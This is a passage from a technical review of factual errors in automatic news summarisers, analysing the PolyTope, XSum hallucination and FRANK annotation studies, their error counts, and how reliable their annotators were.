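Because penalties are divided by the number of words, deleting an unneeded sentence can lower a summary's score. Another summary of the quokka story had 70 words and scored 89.29, with 5 penalty points for an omission and 2.5 for an unneeded 20-word sentence about detectives. Deleting that sentence would have raised the score only to 90, because the remaining penalty would then be divided by 50 words. If the sentence had been longer than 25 words, deleting it would have lowered the score.

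### How reliable the counts are

The three raters came from a language-services company and had backgrounds in linguistics. Each rated all ten summaries of 50 articles without knowing which system had produced which summary. They cross-checked the results, but *SummaC* (2021), which reuses the data to test automatic checkers, notes that only one person annotated each summary. Agreement between raters therefore cannot be calculated from the published labels.

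Huang and colleagues measured agreement on 20 documents and reported a correlation of 0.86. The correlation compares scores, so raters could reach this level without marking the same errors. High correlations are also easier to get when summaries vary a lot in quality, and the systems' scores range from 36.61 to 89.37.

The raters seem to have missed an error in the quokka example. The 70-word summary says the men will appear in court on April 3, the date of the incident, but the article gives April 17. A wrong date is a critical error, and counting it would have reduced the score from 89.29 to 82.14. One example doesn't show how often raters miss errors, but they may have missed other small ones in fluent text.

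The example also suggests that the reference summary influenced what counted as an omission. One recorded omission reads "have been charged for animal cruelty", which matches the reference's "charged for" rather than the article's "charged with". If raters generally took key points from the references, this would help explain why the references scored 96.41, higher than any system, when SummEval's experts had rated them below Lead-3. It would also mean that systems lost points, as they do with ROUGE, for choosing other reasonable details.

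### Errors by system

The table combines PolyTope's two kinds of inaccuracy and its positive-negative errors under "hallucinations". The first four systems are extractive and the rest abstractive.

| System | Additions | Omissions | Hallucinations | Duplications | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 329 | 196 | 0 | 17 | 81.96 |
| TextRank | 272 | 309 | 0 | 12 | 77.07 |
| SummaRuNNer | 156 | 193 | 0 | 36 | 85.43 |
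| BertSumExt | 160 | 185 | 0 | 9 | 86.03 |
| Basic sequence-to-sequence | 125 | 329 | 349 | 139 | 36.61 |
| Pointer-generator | 117 | 286 | 14 | 68 | 72.55 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 143 | 256 | 16 | 11 | 77.80 |
| Bottom-Up | 207 | 287 | 75 | 6 | 67.99 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 165 | 213 | 7 | 3 | 81.52 |
| BART | 135 | 115 | 2 | 2 | 89.37 |

Of the 4,946 errors, 48% were omissions, 37% were additions and 9% were hallucinations. Three-quarters of the hallucinations came from the basic sequence-to-sequence system, which uses one neural network to process the article and another to generate the summary. Raters found two errors of word form and none of word order.

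Omission was the most common error in seven of the ten systems and the second most common in the other three (Lead-3, BART and the basic sequence-to-sequence system). This is partly because some systems draw mainly on the start of an article. The sequence-to-sequence and pointer-generator models from See and colleagues take only the first 400 words and punctuation marks as input. Huang and colleagues found that SummaRuNNer and BertSumExt also took most of their sentences from the beginning, whereas BART drew on the whole article.

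### How copying reduces hallucinations

The basic system can only write words from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot produce "Buhari" if that name isn't in it. See and colleagues noticed that the system often replaced rare words with more common ones. The pointer-generator can also copy words directly from the article.

Both systems use *attention*. Before writing each word, the model spreads a total weight of 1 over the words of the article, giving more to those that seem relevant to the next word. The basic system uses these weights only as a guide when choosing from its vocabulary. The pointer-generator also treats them as the probabilities of copying each word, so that the probability of writing word *w* is

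P(w) = p × (probability of w from the vocabulary) + (1 − p) × (total attention on w in the article).

The model recalculates *p*, the weight on its own vocabulary, at each step. If *p* is 0.2 and 70% of the attention is on "Buhari", the model writes the name with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even though the name's vocabulary probability is zero. In tests, *p* averaged 0.17, so the model mostly copied.

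In the PolyTope counts, copying reduced hallucinations from 349 to 14. It also halved duplications, from 139 to 68, although it wasn't designed to. Huang and colleagues found that almost all of the drop in duplications was in repeated single words, and that the model repeated whole sentences about as often as before.

They also argue that copying causes additions, because the model copies long passages and fails to stop in time. *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (2018) confirms that the pointer-generator copied long passages, including many full sentences of more than 11 words, while most copied phrases in the reference summaries had one to five. But additions fell slightly, from 125 to 117, when copying was introduced, so the counts don't support the argument.

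Copying words from the article doesn't guarantee a faithful summary either, since a model can join accurate fragments into a false statement. Bottom-Up selects words from the article, then runs a pointer-generator that can copy only those words. It had 75 hallucinations, although it beat both pointer-generators on ROUGE-1. In one article, Phillip Pama was charged with killing his neighbour, Leon Yeaman, and got bail. Bottom-Up correctly reported Yeaman's death, but then wrote that "Mr.Yeaman was granted conditional bail on Friday".

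### How coverage stops repetition

After summarising a sentence, a model may attend to it again at the next step and so repeat it in the summary. The *coverage* mechanism keeps a running total of the attention each word of the article has received, and the model uses this total as one input when computing where to attend next.

Giving the model this information was not enough. See and colleagues tried it alone and saw no clear reduction in repetition, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

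coverage penalty = sum over all article words of min(attention now, total attention so far).

The penalty for each word is the smaller of the total attention it has already received and the attention it receives now, so a word with a previous total of 0.9 that now receives 0.6 adds 0.6. A word that has received no attention before adds nothing. Repeating a sentence usually means attending to the same words again, so the penalty discourages repetition. The model is not penalised for ignoring parts of the article, which a summariser must do. The extra training took about two hours, after more than three days for the main model.

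Duplications fell from 68 without coverage to 11 with it. The two systems differ only in coverage, so this is good evidence that it reduces repetition. Omissions also fell, from 286 to 256, perhaps because repetition no longer took up space, but additions rose from 117 to 143. In a story about a man who made his girlfriend sit an exam on Arsenal football club, the system without coverage said twice that she had posted pictures of the test on Twitter. The system with coverage avoided the repetition but ended its summary with 'Oh, and "calculators may be used"'.

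Huang and colleagues suspect that coverage steers the model away from correctly selected content. In cases where the plain pointer-generator produced no repetition, adding coverage lowered the average score from 77.54 to 74.07. But they chose these cases because the plain version had done well in them, so the comparison favours that version.

BART and BertSumExtAbs had even fewer duplications without using coverage. Huang and colleagues credit *pre-training*, in which a model is trained on a large body of general text before it is trained on summaries. However, according to *BART* (2019) and *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019), both systems also used trigram blocking, which compares several possible continuations as the summary is generated and discards any that repeat a three-word sequence. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) says the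 rule is based on the observation that over 99% of three-word sequences in human summaries are unique.

Bottom-Up used the rule as well, and BertSumExt skipped any sentence that shared three consecutive words with one already chosen. The four systems that blocked repeated sequences had the fewest duplications. Pre-training probably helps too. In *A General Contextualized Rewriting Framework for Text Summarization* (2022), removing the rule lowered BertSumExt's ROUGE scores by an average of 0.59 points but changed BART's by only about 0.1, which suggests that BART seldom repeats itself anyway.

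### What extractive systems get wrong

The four extractive systems had no hallucinations, but they can't leave out part of a sentence. Lead-3 had 329 additions, more than two per summary, because the opening of a news story contains details that a summary doesn't need.

PolyTope's zero counts for extractive systems make copying look safer than it is. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries by 16 extractive systems, also on CNN/Daily Mail, for problems that arise between sentences. At least one such problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. Most involved missing context, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to (15.4% of summaries) or a "but" with nothing before it (10.7%). These problems confuse readers but do not necessarily misinform them.

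Outright misstatements were rarer. In 3.9% of summaries a pronoun or similar phrase referred to the wrong thing, and in 1.1% a sentence or fragment was falsely connected to the one next to it. One system that extracts parts of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to climb Everest. Lead-3 had the fewest problems of the 16 systems, probably because consecutive sentences keep their context.

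### True summaries that miss the point

A faithfulness score covers only what a summary includes. In one of the PolyTope articles, the footballer Robin van Persie says he is fit to play against Manchester City, but his manager has ruled him out. A summary that gave only van Persie's statement would be entirely faithful, but most readers would expect him to play. Zhang and colleagues found that 4.9% of extractive summaries were misleading in ways like this, even though they had no faulty pronouns or connections.

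Omission can even improve a faithfulness score. Under the conjunctive rule, a system can raise its score by writing one safe sentence and stopping.

PolyTope deducts as many points for a missing key sentence as for a wrong name, so its overall score is a poor measure of faithfulness. BertSumExt had no hallucinations and BART had two, yet BART scored higher because it left out less. Lead-3, which adds unneeded detail, has almost the same score as BertSumExtAbs, which sometimes misreports the article. Someone who needs an accurate record might prefer Lead-3, so the separate counts are more useful than the total.

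Later researchers have disagreed about how to turn these counts into faithfulness labels. *SummaC* labels a PolyTope summary unfaithful if it has any accuracy error, including an omission or addition. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) and *QAFactEval* (2021) do not count omissions or additions, and *QAFactEval* labels 87.2% of the summaries faithful. Under the *SummaC* labels, an automatic checker is marked wrong if it approves a true but incomplete summary. QuestEval, which also tests how well a summary covers the source, performed best on these labels.

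## Marking invented content in one-sentence BBC summaries

Most systems avoid hallucinations on CNN/Daily Mail by copying from the article, but copying works poorly on XSum. Maynez and colleagues chose XSum for their 2020 study partly for this reason and partly because one sentence is easier to annotate than a paragraph. They found hallucinations in about three-quarters of the machine summaries and in about the same share of those written by journalists.

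### What the annotators marked

The study covers four systems, all trained on XSum. One is the pointer-generator by See and colleagues. Narayan and colleagues built another, TConvS2S, for XSum and gave it the article's topics as extra input. The other two use the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. TranS2S was trained only on XSum, while BertS2S started from BERT, a model pre-trained on general text. Maynez and colleagues left out a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, because it did badly on ROUGE and a similar score. This was a weak reason, since they went on to show that both scores are poor guides to faithfulness.

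Three trained annotators separately marked every span in each summary that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. In the table, a summary counts as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words. The "faithful or true" column also includes summaries that contain a hallucination but were identified as true in a second round of annotation.

| Summaries | Faithful | Faithful or true | Hallucinated (either kind) | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
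|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 24.7% | 27.3% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| TConvS2S | 21.5% | 26.9% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| TranS2S | 20.7% | 25.3% | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |
| BertS2S | 26.9% | 34.7% | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| Journalists' references | 23.1% | – | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |

The total hallucination rate for the journalists' reference summaries falls in the middle of the systems' range, and the references contain extrinsic hallucinations more often than any system's summaries do. Intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, are less common in the references (7.4%) than in the machine summaries (16.9% to 19.9%), and the difference is statistically significant for every system. Some of the 7.4% are probably harmless inferences by a journalist who knew the story, like the "President Obama" example.

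BertS2S was the most faithful system, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to its pre-training. Its summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for TranS2S, which has nearly the same design but no pre-training. But when the researchers tested intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separately, they found no significant difference between the two systems on either type.

Annotators agreed fairly well on individual words, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.67 to 0.73, but the rates still depend heavily on the voting rule. The second round apparently included every machine summary that at least one annotator had marked, which was 1,869 of 2,000, or 93%. Under the unanimous rule, the figure is about 77%. The published rates are therefore conservative, although some marks made by only one annotator are bound to be mistakes.

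The marked spans are also quite coarse. In a sample entry from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, an annotator marked an entire sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy as extrinsic. This affects comparisons between systems. The pointer-generator had the fewest summaries with extrinsic hallucinations, but its marked spans averaged 8.5 words, compared with 6.1 for BertS2S. It had about 30% more words marked as extrinsic than BertS2S.

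In a separate task, annotators read the summaries without the articles and marked repetition and incoherence. They found repetition in 17.5% of the pointer-generator's summaries and incoherence in 20.3%. For BertS2S the figures were 8.7% and 9.5%, and for the references 0% and 0.8%. Neither fault correlated much with faithfulness (both correlations were below 0.07), so readers can't judge whether a summary is faithful by how well it is written.

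### Checking the hallucinations against outside sources

In the second round, annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 marked summaries was true. They were to accept a summary only if they found support for everything in it, either in the article or elsewhere. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.91.

Few of the unfaithful summaries were true. Counting those as acceptable raises BertS2S's share of acceptable summaries by 7.8 percentage points, from 26.9% to 34.7%, and the other systems' shares by between 2.6 and 5.4 points. About two-thirds of the summaries from BertS2S, the best system, would still be unacceptable.

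Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. This holds for the four systems together, but the table implies slightly under 90% for BertS2S, where 64.1% of all summaries had an extrinsic hallucination and 6.6% had one but were still true. More importantly, the figure is based on whole summaries. A summary that adds a correct year and a wrong name counts as false, so the share of individual hallucinations that are false could be much lower.

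The second round left out the references, on the presumption that journalists' summaries are factual. This is reasonable for the BBC, but it means the study has no evidence on how many of the journalists' extra details were correct.

### How automatic scores compare with the annotations

Maynez and colleagues also tested several automatic scores against their labels. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the summaries.

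| Automatic score | Correlation with faithful | Correlation with factual |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

BERTScore works like ROUGE but also counts words with similar meanings. The entailment score is a classifier's estimate of whether the article entails the summary. It did best, even though the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences and applied here to full articles.

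The question-answering score was almost useless. It uses questions generated from the summary and checks whether the answers found in the article match those in the summary. One system generated a summary saying that a coal mine in South Yorkshire had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer found in the article was also "coal". The question presupposed the rest of the sentence, so the matching answer didn't show whether the rest was faithful to the article.

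A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate, so Maynez and colleagues tested whether it was enough to be useful by using the classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Further training on the human annotations recovered about half of that loss and left the faithful share almost unchanged, at 31.7%. Maynez and colleagues warn against using entailment as the only measure, because a system could get a perfect score by copying the article's first sentence.

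### Why the systems add facts

Maynez and colleagues attribute much of the problem to XSum's references, because models trained on them learn to add details that are not in the article. Extrinsic hallucination occurs at similar rates in the references (73.1%) and the machine summaries (63.3% to 71.5%), which fits this explanation.

The pointer-generator's results also fit this explanation. Falke and colleagues found 8% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries unfaithful, compared with 75.3% on XSum. Different annotators and standards can hardly explain such a large gap. But XSum also forces a system to write new sentences instead of copying, which could produce more errors even if the references were clean.

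Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, ran a more direct test. They kept the XSum task the same, but found the unsupported words in the training references and trained a summariser to ignore them.

They first needed a way to detect such words in tens of thousands of references. Their detector splits a summary into pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, and predicts whether the article supports each link. They trained it on 2,000 of the 2,500 summaries from the 2020 study and tested it on the other 500. It separated faithful from unfaithful summaries with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was trained with only a label for each whole summary instead of marked spans, accuracy fell to 71%. Detectors trained on artificial errors, such as swapped names, scored 51% to 54%.

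Goyal and Durrett then ran the detector over the training references and changed the loss to

loss = −Σ mₜ log P(wₜ\*),

where wₜ\* is the reference's word at step *t*, and mₜ is 0 if the detector flags that word and 1 otherwise. In the reference about Cheltenham Town's new striker, for instance, a perfect detector would flag "Brian" and "striker", and the model would gain nothing by learning to guess them.

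Seven Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 50 test articles supported the summaries that three versions of BART produced for it. On average, 37.4% of the judgements were favourable for a model with ordinary training and 46.5% for the model that ignored flagged words. The third model scored 39.1% using Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation method, which drops whole training examples with a high loss.

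This result supports the explanation, but not conclusively. Fifty articles is a small sample, and Goyal and Durrett give no margin of error. The instructions also told workers that most claims would be "at least mildly incorrect", which may have lowered all three scores. On the full test set of about 11,000 articles, the share of summaries with a flagged word fell from 74.0% to 61.4%, but the same detector chose the words to ignore and flagged the words in the summaries, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

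More than half of the judgements were still unfavourable, probably for several reasons. All three models started from a version of BART already trained on the unfiltered references, so the experiment probably understates the benefit of clean data. The detector also missed about one in six of the words that annotators had marked. Finally, removing unsupported words from the references does not train a model to report the article's content correctly. Goyal and Durrett classed 40% of BART's errors on XSum as intrinsic, and flawed references explain those less well because journalists seldom make them.

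Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, also examined where BART had learned the correct details it added to XSum summaries. They trained two models from the same pre-trained BART, one on XSum and one on CNN/Daily Mail, to fill in a missing name or number in a summary. For many of the added details, the XSum model gave the right answer a high probability, while the CNN/Daily Mail model gave it a very low one. This suggests that BART learned many of these facts from XSum's training examples and not from its pre-training.

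### Whether a true addition is a fault

If models learn to add facts from journalists, some of what they add will be correct. Researchers disagree about whether to count these true additions as errors. (An "addition" here is material from outside the article, whereas in PolyTope it is unneeded material from inside it.)

Maynez and colleagues argue for tolerating some content that is not in the article. They point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience needs. Cao and colleagues cite an article on asylum seekers that refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and tells readers why his opinion matters. In *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022) describe such details in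 reference summaries as "not aberrations" but a use of world knowledge to connect the people and ideas in a text.

According to *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries, correct additions also pose less risk than a summary that reverses a finding, and they take less expert knowledge to fix. A checker that treats the two alike can also score human-written summaries too low. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes a test on SciNews, a dataset that pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. When automatic fact-checkers could consult only the paper, they found support for 69% of the claims in the human summaries and 74% of those in summaries by five recent language models. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score rose to about the level seen on other datasets. The writers had added background that was not in the papers to explain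 the science.

SciNews is a favourable case for tolerating outside information, because its readers need explanations. The language models were invited to explain technical terms in their SciNews summaries but told not to add outside information for the study's other four datasets. On those four, the human summaries scored higher than the models' even when the checkers had only the source to check against.

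Other researchers apply the strict rule. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of tests for summaries by language models, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says water is odourless is true, but it still counts as a hallucination. The strict rule makes sense here because someone relying on the summary would not learn that the passage contains a mistake.

Another objection is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested PEGASUS, a summariser whose training data ended before 2020, on later news about politicians who had changed office. One BBC article from 2020 quoted the prime minister on the coronavirus and named Boris Johnson, but the summary began "Prime Minister David Cameron". Adding Cameron's name would have been correct for many articles in the training data.

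Cheang and colleagues found outdated facts in 40% of PEGASUS's summaries of the later BBC articles. They had selected articles where this error could occur and appear to have left out the 28% of summaries on which their two annotators disagreed, so the 40% is not a general error rate. But a version of PEGASUS trained on CNN/Daily Mail made this error in only 4% of summaries of later CNN articles, which again suggests that XSum's references are a cause.

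The David Cameron example shows the main difficulty with tolerating additions. The model produces true and false additions in the same way, by writing what usually goes with the surrounding words, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell them apart. The case for tolerance therefore depends a good deal on how often the additions are true.

### How often the additions are true

Cao and colleagues collected 800 BART summaries of XSum articles and labelled all 2,838 *entities* in them (names, places, dates, numbers and similar items). The article supported 1,921 of these, or 68%. Another 441 (16%) were true but not in the article, and 421 (15%) were additions that were false or that the annotators could not verify. The remaining 55 were intrinsic hallucinations. Just over half of the additions were true. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81.

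This looks very different from the 2020 result, in which about one in ten of the hallucinated BertS2S summaries was true. BART is a stronger model, but much of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. Maynez and colleagues required an entire summary to be true. If a summary contains two additions, each with a 51% chance of being true, both will be true only 26% of the time. Cao and colleagues looked only at entities, so they would miss an invented event that involves no wrong name or number, whereas the earlier annotators marked any unsupported words.

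A study of CNN/Daily Mail seems to show the opposite. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) report that 71% of the entities from outside the document were hallucinations. They generated 77 BART summaries for each article, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and examined entities in 50 of these. By design, half of the 290 entities matched the article exactly and half did not. Most of those that did not match were variants of something in the article, such as a date in another format. The published percentages imply that only 59 entities came from outside the article, and that annotators could not infer 42 of those from the text. With so few cases, the margin of error on the 71% is about 12 percentage points.

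Akani and colleagues count an entity as a hallucination if it can't be inferred from the article, even if an outside source might confirm it, so the 71% is also not a rate of false statements. They would accept "USA" in a summary of an article about New York, but probably not "Jean-Claude" in the one about Mr Juncker. Cao and colleagues measure how many of the entities unsupported by the article are true. So 71% of outside entities could be impossible to infer, and half of those could still be correct.

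Additions are also far rarer on CNN/Daily Mail than on XSum. When Akani and colleagues ran BART in the usual way, an automatic check found at least one entity from outside the article in 3.9% of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 52.5% of XSum summaries. Whether to count true additions as errors therefore matters mostly for datasets like XSum.

Where additions are common, accepting the true ones requires a way to recognise them, so Cao and colleagues built a classifier. It uses the probability of an entity with and without access to the article, and whether the entity appears in the article. False additions tend to have a low probability in both cases, while true ones become likely when the article is provided. The classifier found 85% of the true additions, but only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were.

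## Sorting factual errors by type

"Intrinsic" is a broad label, since an intrinsic hallucination could be a wrong name, verb or date. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors into seven narrower types and had crowd workers look for them in 2,250 summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Researchers now use the resulting dataset, FRANK, to test automatic checkers, but its labels also show what kinds of mistakes summarisers make. Pagnoni and colleagues use "factual" to mean faithful to the article, which they treat as the truth.

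### Seven types of error

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the types with a short text about vaccines, in which the US drug regulator (the FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA, found candidate vaccines and then completed the trials. They expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, although trials have begun.

| Where the error lies | Type | What is wrong | Example |
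|---|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Predicate | The verb or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| | Entity | Who or what took part | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| | Circumstance | The time, place, manner or certainty | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Between statements | Coreference | A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year" (in a summary that never mentions scientists) |
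| | Discourse link | The order of events or the logical connection | "scientists have to show successful human trials, then sequence the DNA of the virus" |
| Not checkable against the source | Out of article | The information is not in the article | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| | Grammar | The sentence is too badly formed to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

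Out-of-article errors are extrinsic hallucinations, and they count as errors even if the added information is true. Predicate, entity, circumstance and link errors are usually intrinsic. The other two types, coreference and grammatical errors, are harder to class as hallucinations. A "they" that refers to nobody confuses readers but may not misrepresent the article, and a meaningless sentence contains no claim to check. FRANK's error rates include both types, so they cover more than hallucinations.

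### How the crowd workers labelled the summaries

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They used summaries from five systems for the CNN/Daily Mail articles and from the four systems Maynez and colleagues had studied for the XSum articles. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each of the 4,942 summary sentences, which they saw within the full summary and next to the article. They first decided whether the sentence was faithful to the article. If it wasn't, they chose one or more error types, or "other".

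Workers had to complete a tutorial and score at least 85% on a test that included every type of error. For each article in the task, they also had to pick out a name that did not appear in it. Pagnoni and colleagues ended some summaries with a sentence they had altered, for example by negating it or scrambling the words, and blocked anyone who labelled fewer than half of these sentences correctly. They blocked 30% of workers at first, but under 10% once they paid bonuses for good scores.

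A sentence counts as unfaithful if at least two of the three workers found an error in it, and a summary counts as unfaithful if any of its sentences does.

### Which errors were most common

Workers found errors in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The table gives the share of each system's summaries that were unfaithful and how often each type of error occurred among that system's errors. The percentages for error types can add up to more than 100 because one sentence can contain several errors.

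| System | Unfaithful summaries | Predicate | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Link | Out of article | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CNN/Daily Mail* | | | | | | | | |
| Basic sequence-to-sequence | 74.8% | 11% | 46% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Bottom-Up | 62.6% | 6% | 56% | 6% | 17% | 9% | 6% | 21% |
| BertSumExtAbs | 27.2% | 10% | 37% | 10% | 23% | 3% | 13% | 10% |
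| Pointer-generator | 26.5% | 4% | 46% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| BART | 23.8% | 4% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 4% | 17% | 17% |
| *XSum* | | | | | | | | |
| Pointer-generator | 96.9% | 16% | 28% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 34% | 13% |
| TranS2S | 96.9% | 10% | 32% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| TConvS2S | 89.8% | 10% | 24% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| BertS2S | 83.7% | 10% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |

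On XSum, out-of-article errors were the most common type for every system, followed by entity errors. On CNN/Daily Mail, entity errors were the most common for every system except BART, which made more coreference errors.

The main text of the paper gives 27% for BART and 23% for BertSumExtAbs (which it calls BERTSum), but its detailed table, used here, reverses the two. The difference is too small to matter either way, particularly since the rates seem to come from only about half of the summaries. No whole number of summaries out of 250 gives 26.5%, but all of the rates fit 147 CNN/Daily Mail articles and 98 XSum articles. These numbers also reproduce the published overall rate of 60%, whereas rates of 43% and 92% on the full set would give about 65%. The data page for the FRANK Benchmark lists 499 articles, so labels were collected for the other half too. With 147 summaries per system,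 the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the results cannot be used to rank BART, BertSumExtAbs and the pointer-generator.

### Errors between sentences

Pagnoni and colleagues argue that pre-training mainly reduces errors within a statement, and that errors of reference and linkage between statements remain a challenge. A rough test is to multiply each system's error rate by the share of its errors that are of each type. Per 100 summaries, the basic system made about 52 errors within statements and BART made about 9, a drop of more than 80%. Errors between statements dropped from about 15 to about 9, or by about 40%.

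But the pointer-generator, which has no pre-training, shows a similar pattern, with about 13 errors within statements and 10 between them. It also has the highest share of coreference errors of any system. Pagnoni and colleagues nevertheless write that errors between sentences make up a larger share for the two pre-trained systems than for the others.

Copying could explain the pattern in all three systems, because a copied sentence keeps its facts but can lose its context, as Zhang and colleagues found in extractive summaries. However, the numbers are small. For example, BART's percentages are consistent with a total of only 24 cases, including eight coreference errors and one link error. XSum provides no further evidence, because a one-sentence summary has almost no room for errors between sentences.

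### How far the workers agreed

The workers' judgements of whether a sentence was faithful had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.58, and on average 91% of the workers agreed with the majority. The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because with three workers and two possible answers at least two always agree, which makes 67% the lowest possible figure. An average of 91% means that the workers were unanimous on about 73% of sentences.

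The workers agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39. Pagnoni and colleagues call this moderate, but it falls just short of that range on Landis and Koch's scale. They calculated this kappa only for sentences that all three workers had called unfaithful, which are probably the clearest cases.

Workers often disagreed about whether an error was a wrong predicate or came from outside the article. If an article describes a dispute between two companies and the summary says that one sued the other, one worker might see a wrong verb and another an invented lawsuit. Other studies had similar problems. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) had crowd workers label 100 summaries three times each. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for whether a summary contained an extrinsic error, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors. *Self-Consistent Decoding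 for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) simplified FRANK's types because agreement on them had been low.

Coreference errors were the easiest to overlook. When two workers chose this type and the third disagreed, the third said there was no error in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues had also noticed workers overlooking these errors in the practice tutorials. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and may not notice that the summary never mentions them, even after instructions to watch for this. FRANK therefore probably undercounts coreference errors, and people who read only the summary are more likely to be confused by them than the workers were.

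### Whether naming the types makes the decision more objective

Pagnoni and colleagues claim that dividing errors into defined types makes the yes/no decision more objective. They cite a kappa of 0.86 between the workers' majority vote and one expert, compared with the 0.74 that Falke and colleagues reached.

This result is compatible with the much lower agreement among the workers, because a majority vote is more reliable than any one worker. If each worker is independently right 90% of the time, all three will agree on 73% of sentences, which is the observed rate, and the majority will be right on 97%.

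The sample also makes a high kappa easier to reach, because its 201 data points come from both datasets. The paper describes them as coming from 20 summaries, but those would contain only about 40 sentences, so they more likely come from all the systems' summaries of 20 articles. Suppose 160 of 200 sentences are from CNN/Daily Mail, where 15% are unfaithful, and 40 are from XSum, where 90% are. Someone who called every XSum sentence unfaithful and every CNN/Daily Mail sentence faithful, without reading any, would match the expert on 172 sentences, for a kappa of 0.63. The workers did clearly better than that, but Falke and colleagues used only CNN/Daily Mail, so their 0.74 isn't a fair comparison.

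Learning the error types may well have helped FRANK's workers to spot errors, but the study doesn't show that it did. A proper test would have similar workers label the same sentences with and without the types. Pagnoni and colleagues ran a pilot in which people rated whole summaries on a scale, and agreement was lower, but this changed the unit and the scale as well as removing the types. Careful screening could also account for much of the agreement in FRANK. In *LongEval*, freelancers agreed far more closely than crowd workers on the same yes/no task.

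### Misleading sentences and malformed ones

A typology from the year before gives some reason for doubt. For *Truth or Error?*, an Eval4NLP workshop paper, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) asked six people at a news company to sort 393 summary sentences into piles of similar errors. The researchers then developed two sets of categories from the piles and gave each faulty sentence a label from both.

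One set of error types describes what the system did to the article's words: it left out necessary words, combined passages wrongly, invented something, or failed to rewrite a sentence for its new context. The other set describes the effect on the reader. A *malformed* sentence is ungrammatical or makes no sense, while a *misleading* one could give the reader a false belief.

Three annotators, the paper's authors, tested the categories on four systems' summaries of 30 articles. Kappa was 0.46 for the first set and 0.44 for the second. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence contained an error at all, so the detailed categories did not make that decision easy even for the people who designed them. Two of the three missed the error in "Schwab is a nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider". The article uses that description for the company Schwab works for.

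One annotator then labelled the summaries of another 170 articles. The table covers all 200 articles and counts a summary as malformed only if it has no misleading sentence.

| System | Pre-trained | Malformed summaries | Misleading summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | No | 26% | 12% |
| Fast-abs-rl | No | 41% | 32% |
| Transformer-LM | Yes | 17% | 19% |
| BertSumExtAbs | Yes | 16% | 23% |

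The pre-trained systems wrote fewer malformed summaries, but the pointer-generator's summaries were misleading least often. Copying probably helped, since Lux and colleagues found that heavily rewritten sentences were more than twice as likely to be misleading as those that stayed close to the article.

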